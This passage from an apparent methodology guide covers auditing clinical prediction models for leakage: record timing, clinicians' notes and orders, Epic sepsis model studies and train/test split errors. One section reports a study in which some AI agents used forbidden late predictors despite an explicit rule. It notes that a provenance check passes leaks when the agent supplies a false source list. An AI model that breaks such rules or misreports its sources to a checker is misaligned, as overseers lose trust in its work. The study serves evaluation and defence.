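In the last step, the auditor replays individual patients' records in the order the entries became readable. In this invented example, the patient had an admission order at noon on Monday, so the prediction moment is noon on Tuesday.

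| Entry | Event time | Storage time | Readable at noon on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | Monday 18:05 | Monday 18:40 | Yes |
| Positive blood culture | Monday 14:00 | Wednesday 09:00 | No |
| High creatinine | Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 14:00 | No |
| Procedure code for ventilation | Tuesday 10:00 | Nine days later | No |

A query that selects by event time would give the model all four entries, three more than ward staff had. Clinicians can read such timelines with the auditor and point out anything that appears before staff could have known it. Albu and colleagues give the example of items from the intensive-care system that appear before the patient reached intensive care.

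Reading patient timelines is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If a leak affects 2% of patients, a random sample of 50 timelines has a 64% chance of including at least one affected patient.

Albu and colleagues recommend using software to process every admission twice, once from the complete record and once in stages, using only the data up to each prediction. If the results differ, some part of the code uses data from after the prediction. But if both versions rely on when events happened rather than when they were recorded, the results will agree and still be wrong. Developers can catch this error by having the live system save each row of predictors as it makes a prediction, for instance during a silent trial, and comparing those rows with the ones they rebuild later from the database.

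The five steps do not cover predictors that were recorded on time but reflect what clinicians already suspect, or leaks that enter when developers split the data or fill in missing values, so auditors need separate tests for these problems.

### Clinical notes

*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that avoiding leakage takes more than excluding information from the future. Clinical notes are the clearest example. Doctors and nurses write down what they expect to happen, so a note can reveal the outcome being predicted even when its storage time is correct.

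Cho, Sutari and colleagues studied models that predict whether a patient will go home the day after planned spine surgery (*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, 2026). They filtered the notes by time, trained a language model on the rest, and measured how much each word contributed to its predictions. "Discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest contributors. A companion paper on 1,956 operations, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), quotes typical phrases from the day of surgery, including "anticipate discharge tomorrow" and "likely home POD1" (POD1 is the first day after the operation).

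Whether such a phrase counts as leakage depends on who will read the prediction. The surgeon who wrote it learns nothing from a model that repeats it. A bed manager who hasn't read the notes might learn something, but could get the same information by searching for the phrase. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate leakage from legitimate planning.

The time filter also covered a longer period for one group than for the other. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onward, so it would keep notes from days 0 to 3 for a patient who left on day 5. A note that mentions the third day after surgery then shows that the patient did not go home on the first.

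Removing keywords weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it. The companion paper gives the example "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". With "tomorrow" blanked out, any reader can still guess the plan. Removing keywords also loses useful text, since "discharge" can mean fluid from an infected wound and "dc" can mean that a doctor stopped a drug.

Masking the most influential discharge words lowered the AUROC of the notes-only model from 0.88 to 0.85. When Cho and colleagues combined masked notes with other data, three of four models flagged nobody at a threshold of 50%. They conclude that masking makes models more cautious, but the comparison is doubtful because the tests with and without this masking seem to have used different patients or labels. When a model flags nobody, the share of its negative predictions that are correct equals the share of patients who stayed. The paper reports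 this share as 96%, which means 4% went home the next day, compared with 22% (70 of 313) in the test without this masking.

In a mortality model, the equivalent phrases concern comfort care. Albu and colleagues describe models that predict death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw treatment, when everyone at the bedside already knows the outcome. One remedy they suggest is to widen the label to include contact with a palliative care team or transfer to one, as well as death, so that predictions have to come before that contact.

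The auditor can measure the effect without changing the model. Suppose the 24-hour model flags 280 of the 500 patients who die, a sensitivity of 56%. Clinicians read the notes stored before hour 24 and find that 150 of the 500 already had a plan for comfort care. The model flagged 140 of these 150, and 140 of the other 350, or 40%. If the purpose of the alert is to find patients whose decline staff have not recognised, 40% is the figure to report. Reading the notes works better than a keyword search because staff may record a comfort care plan only by writing that the family "understands the situation".

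### Models built by AI agents

Some developers now let AI agents choose the predictors. In these agents, a language model writes and runs code to reach a goal. Bao and colleagues tested whether such agents would use late predictors. In the main task, an agent received simulated records from several hospitals and had to build a model to predict death in hospital. The available predictors included three late ones: complications that arose during the stay, procedures and length of stay. Under one set of instructions, the agent had to maximise AUROC and was given no prediction moment. Under another, it had to predict at admission and use no later information.

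| Model | Test period in 2026 | Runs with a late predictor, no rule given | Runs with a late predictor, rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Unlike the other newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 left out the late predictors without being told to, after confirming that they raised the AUROC. Its three runs used a chat interface with different tools, so they are not directly comparable with the other models' runs.

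The two August models often broke the rule even when they were given it. Adding a warning that a program would check for leakage reduced violations to 5 in 10 runs for DeepSeek V3 and to none for GPT-4o. The raw logs of the August runs no longer exist, and the software and settings changed between the two periods, so the table does not prove that newer models follow the rule better. Ten runs is also a small sample, and a result of 0 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The September DeepSeek result comes from a second batch, which the team made its main one because many answers in the first were unreadable.

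The agents that were given no rule against late predictors broke no instruction by choosing them. A simple program without a language model, which adds whichever predictor improves the score most, also chose the three late predictors in all 10 runs, whether the target was AUROC or AUPRC. A human analyst with the same data and target would have the same incentive to use them. The safest course is to remove inadmissible predictors before the agent or analyst sees the data, which requires the source-and-timing table.

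Bao and colleagues check the finished model with a program that traces each predictor to its sources and rejects any derived predictor whose sources the agent has not declared. They compared this provenance check with a filter that searches for forbidden names. When they gave the late columns neutral or misleading names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, the filter's detections fell from ten out of ten to none, while the provenance check still caught all ten. The provenance check also made no errors on 90 labelled test cases.

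However, the check relies on the agent to declare its sources accurately. When the researchers supplied a false list, the leak passed every time. An auditor should therefore derive the sources from the code that ran, not from the agent's description of it.

Independent experts have not validated the benchmark. Bao and colleagues decided themselves which predictors count as late in the real data, and a study comparing their decisions with those of clinicians and statisticians is still under way. Their decision to accept diagnoses flagged as present on admission in records from Chinese hospitals is open to question. If coders there assign the flags after discharge, as US coders do, those diagnoses fail the storage-time rule.

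### Why leakage raises AUPRC more than AUROC

On 430,731 MIMIC admissions, including predictors that were recorded too late raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated records and in records from Chinese hospitals.

This happens because deaths are rare and the two measures count different things. Suppose that among 10,000 admissions with 200 deaths, a model without leakage flags 100 of the patients who died and 400 survivors at a given threshold. Its precision is 100/500, or 20%. Now suppose a leak lowers the scores of 375 of those survivors to just below the threshold and changes nothing else. Precision rises to 100/125, or 80%.

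AUROC is the fraction of the 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of a patient who died and a survivor that the model ranks correctly. The move can correct at most 100 × 375 = 37,500 of these pairs, so the AUROC rises by less than 0.02. Most survivors already ranked below most of the patients who died, and the leak only rearranges the top of the list. Alerts come from the top of the list, and precision changes a great deal there, which also changes the AUPRC a great deal.

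If removing a suspect predictor lowers the AUROC by only 0.02, an auditor should calculate the AUPRC on the same patients, and the positive predictive value and net benefit at the chosen threshold, before dismissing the predictor as harmless. In Bao and colleagues' MIMIC test, the leaking model had a net benefit of 0.0138 at a 5% threshold, compared with 0.0085 after it was retrained without the late predictors, so the leak had overstated the benefit by about 60%.

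## Testing whether the model only repeats what clinicians already suspect

A predictor can pass every check on storage times and still leak the outcome. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient, suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 9:00. The order enters the record within seconds, so a model that runs at 9:15 may use it. If the order raises the predicted risk and triggers an alert, the alert only repeats a suspicion the doctor has already acted on.

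Yang and colleagues treat predictors that carry a clinician's judgement as a separate problem from information recorded too late. Their examples include imaging, consultations, an unplanned test for lactate (a blood marker of severe illness) and how often staff take observations. Such predictors can improve a model's score, but developers who use them must separately define what the model can do. Lasko and colleagues likewise count the start of antibiotics for sepsis as a leak, and contrast it with signs of the illness itself, such as fever or a fast pulse.

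### How well clinicians' actions predict on their own

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates data that exist because a clinician chose to act, such as prescriptions and non-routine test orders, from other data in the record, such as routine measurements. One blood test can supply both kinds, since the order reflects a clinician's judgement and the result describes the patient. The paper cites evidence that patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual time were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

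To find out how much clinicians' actions alone can predict, the team trained neural networks on hospital charges, which list what staff did but not what the tests showed. The data covered 42.9 million admissions to US hospitals. The models received demographic details, facts known at admission and the charges from the first day.

| Outcome | AUROC with charges | AUROC of published models using the full record |
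|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with scores like those in the middle column may only be repeating what clinicians already suspect, and that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients has to score higher. This is a sensible minimum. The gap between the columns is larger than it looks. For death in hospital, using the full record cuts the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order from 11% to 5%. The two columns also come from different patients and hospitals, and some of the 0.89 comes from age and other facts that involve no clinical judgement. An auditor can make a fairer comparison by training an orders-only model on the same patients as the model under audit.

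A model that relies on orders can also produce false alarms. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out after a normal result, the model may still rate the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. Auditors can look for this by reading the charts of flagged patients whose test results were normal.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that gave each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Its predictors included antibiotics. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

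*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

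Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from bills and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh says this definition has little clinical meaning, though he adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

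Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also lower the model's sensitivity from 33% and would not change its AUROC of 0.63.

Studies at other hospitals found similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with single sites between 0.54 and 0.72. Two of the three studies covered overlapping periods at Michigan, so the sites are not all independent. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals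 where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

### Scoring the model before treatment began

All those results include scores that the model produced after doctors had started to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these scores affected the results, using the scores that the live system had stored for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of these hospitalisations (4.9%).

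The team treated an order for intravenous fluids, antibiotics, a lactate measurement or a blood culture as a sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis. In 84.8% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lactate order was most often the earliest. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, compared with 46 minutes for cultures and 43 for lactate.

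The researchers then cut each patient's record at different points and kept the highest score before the cut.

| Scores used | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the frequency of sepsis, so staff would have found about as many cases by picking the same number of patients at random. Of the cases that the model flagged before the patient met the criteria, it flagged nearly half only after a clinician had placed one of the orders.

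The AUROC depended on which order the team used as the cutoff, and was 0.61 before fluids and 0.53 before blood cultures. The fluids cutoff made little difference partly because doctors ordered fluids in only 29% of cases, typically a few minutes after patients met the criteria. When the team grouped the orders, the AUROC was 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first test (lactate or culture). Kamran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relied on doctors' intuition, though they note that tests also tend to come earlier than treatment, which makes prediction harder.

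### Less data, harder cases and unequal windows

AUROC can fall when predictions are cut off earlier even if the model did not copy clinicians, because early in a stay any model has less data and the illness is less visible. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided these patients into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew.

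They also built a comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits.

| | Epic's model | Model without clinicians' orders |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AUROC before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fall | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The second model could not use orders, so its fall of 0.09 must have other causes. If those causes affected Epic's model equally, only about 0.06 of its 0.15 fall, from 0.62 to 0.47, came from its use of orders. This estimate is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that the full fall overstates how much Epic's model relies on clinicians.

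The length of the scoring windows probably helped push the AUROC reliably below 0.5, since a merely uninformative model should score close to 0.5. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and a longer window gives more chances for a high score. Patients without sepsis who never received one of the four orders were scored over their whole stay, and the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, and most had an order before that.

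Suppose a model drew a new random number for each patient every hour. The maximum for a patient scored for 4 hours would exceed the maximum for a patient scored for 76 hours only 4 times in 80, an AUROC of 0.05. The effect reverses when scores run to discharge. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, so random numbers would give an AUROC of about 268/(268 + 86), or 0.76. A real patient's successive scores resemble each other, so the distortion is much smaller, but it affects all three of the study's main figures.

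The four orders are also imperfect signs of suspicion. Surgeons give antibiotics to prevent infection, and some lactate tests come from a standard set of orders. Cutting off the predictions at such an order discards some that could still have been useful. A doctor may also suspect sepsis for an hour and discuss it with a nurse before ordering anything, and the model's scores from that hour then count as early.

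Many sepsis definitions require a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is labelled as not having it. If a model flagged that patient, it would appear to have raised a false alarm. For labels that depend on local practice in this way, *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that leaves out antibiotics.

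### A procedure for any model

The auditor can run most of this test without access to the model, using stored scores and order times. The steps below use Kamran and colleagues' cutoff but compare patients at the same hour, so their time windows are equal.

1. Before looking at results, ask clinicians which actions show that they suspect the outcome. For kidney injury, the list might include a call to a kidney specialist or stopping a drug that harms the kidneys. Leave out routine actions, such as antibiotics before surgery.
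2. Find the earliest listed action for each patient, whether or not the patient later had the outcome. Use the time of the order, because the suspicion existed before the result.
3. Choose fixed hours after admission. At each one, keep the patients who are still in hospital and have had neither the outcome nor a listed action.
4. Measure how well the latest score predicts the outcome over a fixed period, such as the next 12 hours. Report the same measures for the patients who already had a listed action.
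5. On the same patients, test a model that uses no clinicians' orders and another that uses only orders. The first must not use the presence or number of test results either, because a lactate value reveals that someone ordered lactate.
6. Repeat the test with each action alone and with a shorter and a longer list.

Step 6 follows Yang and colleagues, who recommend checking whether the result holds with other signs of recognition. If the AUROC is 0.75 with one reasonable list of signs and 0.55 with another, the auditor should report both values and read charts to see which list better matches what clinicians thought.

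Here is an invented result for a sepsis model at hour 6.

| | No listed order yet | Order already placed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Sepsis in the next 12 hours | 70 | 150 | 220 |
| Flagged | 350 | 500 | 850 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 14 | 120 | 134 |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 80% | 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 24% | 16% |

A report that gave only the last column would make the alert look useful. Among patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, the model does provide some information, since sepsis is four times as common in flagged patients (4%) as in the whole group (1%). But it finds only 14 of 70 cases and raises 24 false alerts for each one it finds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the threshold the hospital set in its protocol.

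For a model that runs once, such as the 24-hour mortality model, the auditor keeps the prediction time fixed and splits the patients by whether a listed action came before hour 24. The comparison of patients with and without a comfort care plan was one such test.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among its inputs, so clinicians' actions can still influence the score. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used this version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

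Epic responded to the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues by saying that most of the studies covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic pointed to the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, which tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters. In addition to the usual analysis, this study included one that moved the cutoff time to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

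| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before recognition, in flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Median stay without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The second version did better than the first on the same patients at every site, both before patients met the criteria and before clinicians recognized the condition. This is good evidence of improvement, but three features of the study may make the second version look better than it is.

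Clinicians saw the later version's alerts during the study, while the first version ran silently. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the study could count the alert as a prediction made before clinicians recognized sepsis, and those orders could contribute to the sepsis label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but respond that sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

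The study also included emergency visits, many of them short, so patients without sepsis had few chances to reach a high score, whereas those in the earlier Michigan study had days. Finally, the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

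In a silent trial, clinicians don't see the model's alerts, so the alerts can't influence the results. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. Then, at every hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. With this method, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

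Wong and colleagues also assessed individual predictions with a 12-hour horizon and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. Local retraining may explain part of the difference, and the method of averaging may explain another part, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour. Nearly three-quarters of their sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so giving higher scores early in the stay improves a model's measured performance when all hours are pooled, but not within a single hour.

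Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. A false alarm soon after arrival could mute the alert just before sepsis began. An auditor should test the alerts with the same muting rule the ward will use. The study did not exclude scores recorded after the first order, so it does not show how the model performs with muting before clinicians recognize sepsis.

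Newer tools are now also marketed as being ahead of clinicians. *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared such a product. A hospital can test the claim on its own patients with the procedure above.

### Benefits that the test does not measure

Epic responded to Kamran and colleagues mainly by saying that the first model had helped patients elsewhere. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with different workflows had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without increasing antibiotic use. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients also spent fewer days in hospital when their doctors received the alerts.

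These results and the AUROC of 0.47 can both be correct. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still reach a nurse or pharmacist who did not share it, or remind a busy doctor that nobody has given the antibiotics. But a hospital that wants a reminder should compare the model with a simple rule, such as sending a message if a patient has had no antibiotics an hour after a high lactate result. If the rule works as well, the hospital does not need the model.

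The most recent study of outcomes is *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026). It compared 86,884 inpatient encounters from before one health system began showing clinicians the scores from Epic's sepsis model with 14,254 from the four months after. To adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, the researchers trained models on the earlier period and used them to estimate what would have happened in the later period without the alerts.

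| | Expected without alerts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The study concludes that the alerts brought a net benefit, but the size of the fall in deaths is a reason for caution. A difference of 0.61 percentage points is about 87 deaths among 14,254 encounters. If 5% of the encounters involved sepsis, as in Kamran and colleagues' study, there were about 710 cases. Between 7% and 13% of patients with sepsis died in hospital in the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, which would mean 50 to 92 deaths here. The alerts would therefore have had to prevent about as many deaths as sepsis normally causes. Something else probably changed too, such as the season, staffing or the mix of patients, but the study had no comparison hospital that could show it. A trial that randomly assigned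 wards or patients to receive alerts would give a much firmer answer.

### When clinicians' suspicion is an acceptable predictor

Davis and colleagues argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that some leakage is appropriate. They ask developers and clinicians to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. An auditor can apply these terms to a blood culture order in a sepsis model.

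Cadence is when and how often the model makes a prediction. If it runs every 15 minutes, a culture order can trigger an alert while the doctor is still at the bedside. The order may be many hours old when the model runs only once each morning, and the useful prediction is then what will happen to a patient staff are already treating.

Perspective concerns who reads the score and what that person already knows. Like the surgeons' discharge notes, a culture order gives new information only to staff who did not write it, such as a senior doctor who arrives in the morning. Applicability concerns which patients the hospital will score. If the hospital scores only patients who already have a culture order, the presence of an order cannot separate those with sepsis from those without.

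| Use of the score | Is the culture order acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Frequent alerts to the treating doctor, meant to catch unsuspected sepsis | No |
| A watch list for a nurse who covers the whole hospital | Yes, if the model does better than a plain list of new culture orders |
| Ranking patients under investigation by their risk of getting worse | Yes |
| Forecasting how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need tomorrow | Yes, while ordering habits stay the same |

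The condition in the last row applies to the other acceptable uses too, because a model that draws on clinicians' actions works only as long as clinicians keep acting as they did in the training data. If doctors start to trust the alert and wait for it before ordering a culture, the model loses the predictor that made it accurate. The auditor can watch for this after deployment by tracking how often, and how early in the stay, doctors order cultures for patients the model has not flagged.

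## Checking the split between training and test data

A model's test score can be wrong if information about the test set reached the model during training, even when the test set has the right patients, sound labels and predictors that were available at the time of prediction. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own check.

### The same patient on both sides

Developers often assign 80% of rows at random to training and 20% to testing. If each row is an admission, a patient with five admissions has all of them in the training set with probability 0.8⁵ and all in the test set with probability 0.2⁵. The patient therefore appears in both sets with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or about 67%.

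The overlap looks worse when we start from the admissions in the test set. If one of those five admissions is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in training is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. For a patient with only two admissions, it is 80%.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, show how far having the same patients in the development and test data can distort a result. They trained models to predict eight diagnoses from MIMIC chest X-rays and health records. At first they split 29,083 X-rays of 10,479 patients at random, so 76.9% of the test X-rays came from patients who were also in the development data. They measured performance with F2, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and gives more weight to sensitivity. Models that used only the health records scored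 0.930 on patients seen in development and 0.322 on the rest. Flagging everyone would have scored 0.335.

The team also built a lookup table that, without any learning, finds a development row with identical health record data and copies its label. It scored 0.717 on the whole test set, compared with 0.737 for the best models. The effect was this large because the dataset gives all of a patient's X-rays the same labels and the same record data, taken from a single admission, whereas ordinary admissions vary more.

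Having the same patients in the training and test data inflates a model's score when each patient's rows tend to share a label. This happens in readmission models, and when every hour of a stay is labelled with the stay's final outcome. If the data has one row per admission, the overlap may not raise the score of a model that predicts death in hospital, because every patient who dies survived all their earlier admissions.

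Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of having the same person's voice recordings in both training and test data when detecting Parkinson's disease. With 195 recordings from 32 people, the AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings on one side of the split. They also changed the weighting of cases and the number of test rounds, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. In a second dataset, with 5,875 recordings from 42 people, they changed only the grouping. The model explained about 10% of the variation in disease severity before the change, and afterward it did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

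The auditor counts the patient identifiers that appear in both the training and test data. There should be none. If there are any, the auditor scores the model separately on test patients who appear in the training data and those who don't. The auditor should also check how the software splits the data for cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each in turn after training on the others. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that GroupKFold, a common tool for keeping each patient's records together, does not assign patients to new folds when developers shuffle the rows. Ten repeats may then all use the same split, which makes the result look more stable than it is.

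### Near-duplicate records

Splitting by patient fails if one patient has two identifiers, or if two merged databases contain the same admission. The auditor can look for training and test rows that match on date of birth, sex and several laboratory values, then find each test row's closest training row and read the most similar pairs.

Duplicates between training and test data inflate measured performance more for some types of model than for others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied 20% of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data of eight datasets. AUROC rose by 0.015 on average, by 0.026 for random forests and by 0.007 for logistic regression. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar pattern across six types of model and up to 2,047 datasets. Unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly, gained the most.

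### Steps fitted on all the data

Before training, developers usually put predictors on a common scale, fill in missing values and drop predictors that seem useless. If they do this before splitting the data, the test patients influence the result. The effect varies greatly between steps. Standard references emphasize scaling the most, according to Roth, but scaling before the split barely changes the score.

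| Step carried out on all the data | Change in AUROC, Sharma | Change in AUROC, Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with the median | −0.001 | Not tested |
| Choosing predictors by their link with the outcome | +0.019 | +0.018 where there was more than one predictor per ten rows |
| Replacing categories with their outcome rates | +0.024 | +0.021 |

The first two steps use only the predictors, while the last two use the test patients' outcomes. For example, developers might replace each postcode with the death rate among its patients. If a postcode has two patients and one is in the test set, that patient's outcome determines half of the new value. When Sharma used random categories unrelated to the outcome, the AUROC still rose by 0.059 with about two rows per category and by 0.006 with fifty.

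Choosing predictors on all the data does the most harm when there are many predictors and few patients. In a third dataset, Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity from the blood of each of 59 people. Even if none of these were related to Parkinson's disease, about 22 would pass a significance test at the 0.001 level by chance. Using everyone's diagnoses to choose predictors raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.998. Choosing the most variable measurements, without looking at the diagnoses, had no effect on the AUROC.

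This is a small risk for a mortality model with 100 predictors and 16,000 training admissions, but a model whose predictors are selected from thousands of diagnosis codes or words in notes is closer to the gene example. Sharma's averages are a rough guide at best, because the datasets included ones on flowers and wines, and Sharma deliberately added noise predictors.

Developers can keep test data out of training by splitting the data first and fitting every step on the training set alone. An auditor who has the code can check this by shuffling the outcome labels between patients and rerunning the whole pipeline. Shuffled labels have no real relationship to the predictors, so the AUROC should average 0.5 over several shuffles. A higher average means that test labels are reaching the model. If the auditor gives all of a patient's rows the same shuffled label, the check also reveals whether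 patients appear in both the training and test sets.

### Oversampling before the split

When an outcome is rare, some developers copy the records of patients who had it until the two groups are equal in size. This is called oversampling. A variant called SMOTE creates artificial patients whose values lie between those of two real ones.

Suppose developers balance a dataset of 20,000 admissions, including 500 deaths, by duplicating the death records until there are as many as the 19,500 survivor records. Each death now appears 39 times. If the developers then split the rows 80/20 at random, practically every death in the test set also has a copy in the training set.

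Roth found that oversampling raised the AUROC by an average of 0.247 with 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000. Roth also found that SMOTE was no safer than plain copying. Roth writes in one passage that the copies stayed in the training data, but such large increases are hard to explain unless some copies reached the test set.

The quickest check is to compare the outcome rate in the test set with the cohort's, which it should match. If half the test patients died when the true rate is 2.5%, the developers oversampled before the split. The positive predictive value will also be too high. At a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 84%, it is 79% in the balanced test set but 9% on the ward. Leaving out oversampling does little harm to performance. After Bui and colleagues had separated the training and test patients, no balancing method raised the average F2 by more than 0.01.

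### Tuning on the test set

Developers try many versions of a model. If they pick the version with the highest score on the test set and report that score, it is partly due to luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured value has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average.

Roth chose the best of ten model versions by their test scores and found that its AUROC was 0.040 higher than that of a version picked at random. This comparison overstates the effect of leakage, because some versions really are better than others. The gap was still 0.039 in datasets of 10,000 rows, and Roth attributes what is left of it in large datasets to these real differences.

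The auditor asks for a list of every model, threshold and set of predictors that the developers evaluated on the test data. Few teams will have kept such a list, so it is safer to test the finished model on patients admitted after the developers stopped changing it. If too few of these patients are available, the developers can use nested cross-validation, making all their choices on inner folds within the training data and using the outer folds only to measure performance.

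Cross-validation also causes a problem for pass criteria based on a confidence interval, because the folds share most of their training data and so their scores are not independent. Roth found that the usual 95% interval from five folds contained the AUROC from a large separate test set only 55% of the time.

### Test labels in a language model's prompt

Language models can leak information between training and test data even when the data are split by patient. In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find signs of shared decision-making in 21 recorded consultations with the families of 19 children. In one version, the prompt included four labelled examples from other patients. The team ran the language model once for every patient, stored its answers and used them as predictors in a second model.

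The leak appeared when the team tested the second model. Suppose it held out patient A. The stored answer for A correctly came from a prompt without A's labels, but the second model had trained on the stored answers for patients B and C, whose prompts could include A's labelled examples. This happened for 3 of the 19 held-out patients. The team could not quantify the effect and left the affected results out of its main findings. Choosing the examples and running the prompts again for each held-out patient, using only the remaining patients' labels, would fix the leak but take more computing time.

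A pretrained model's training data may also overlap with a study's data. Bui and colleagues used the image model RAD-DINO and found that its published training list included 96.6% of their X-rays. RAD-DINO was trained without the diagnoses, so the overlap may be harmless, but for comparison they added a second image model that had not been trained on any of the X-rays.

### Testing for identity and timing

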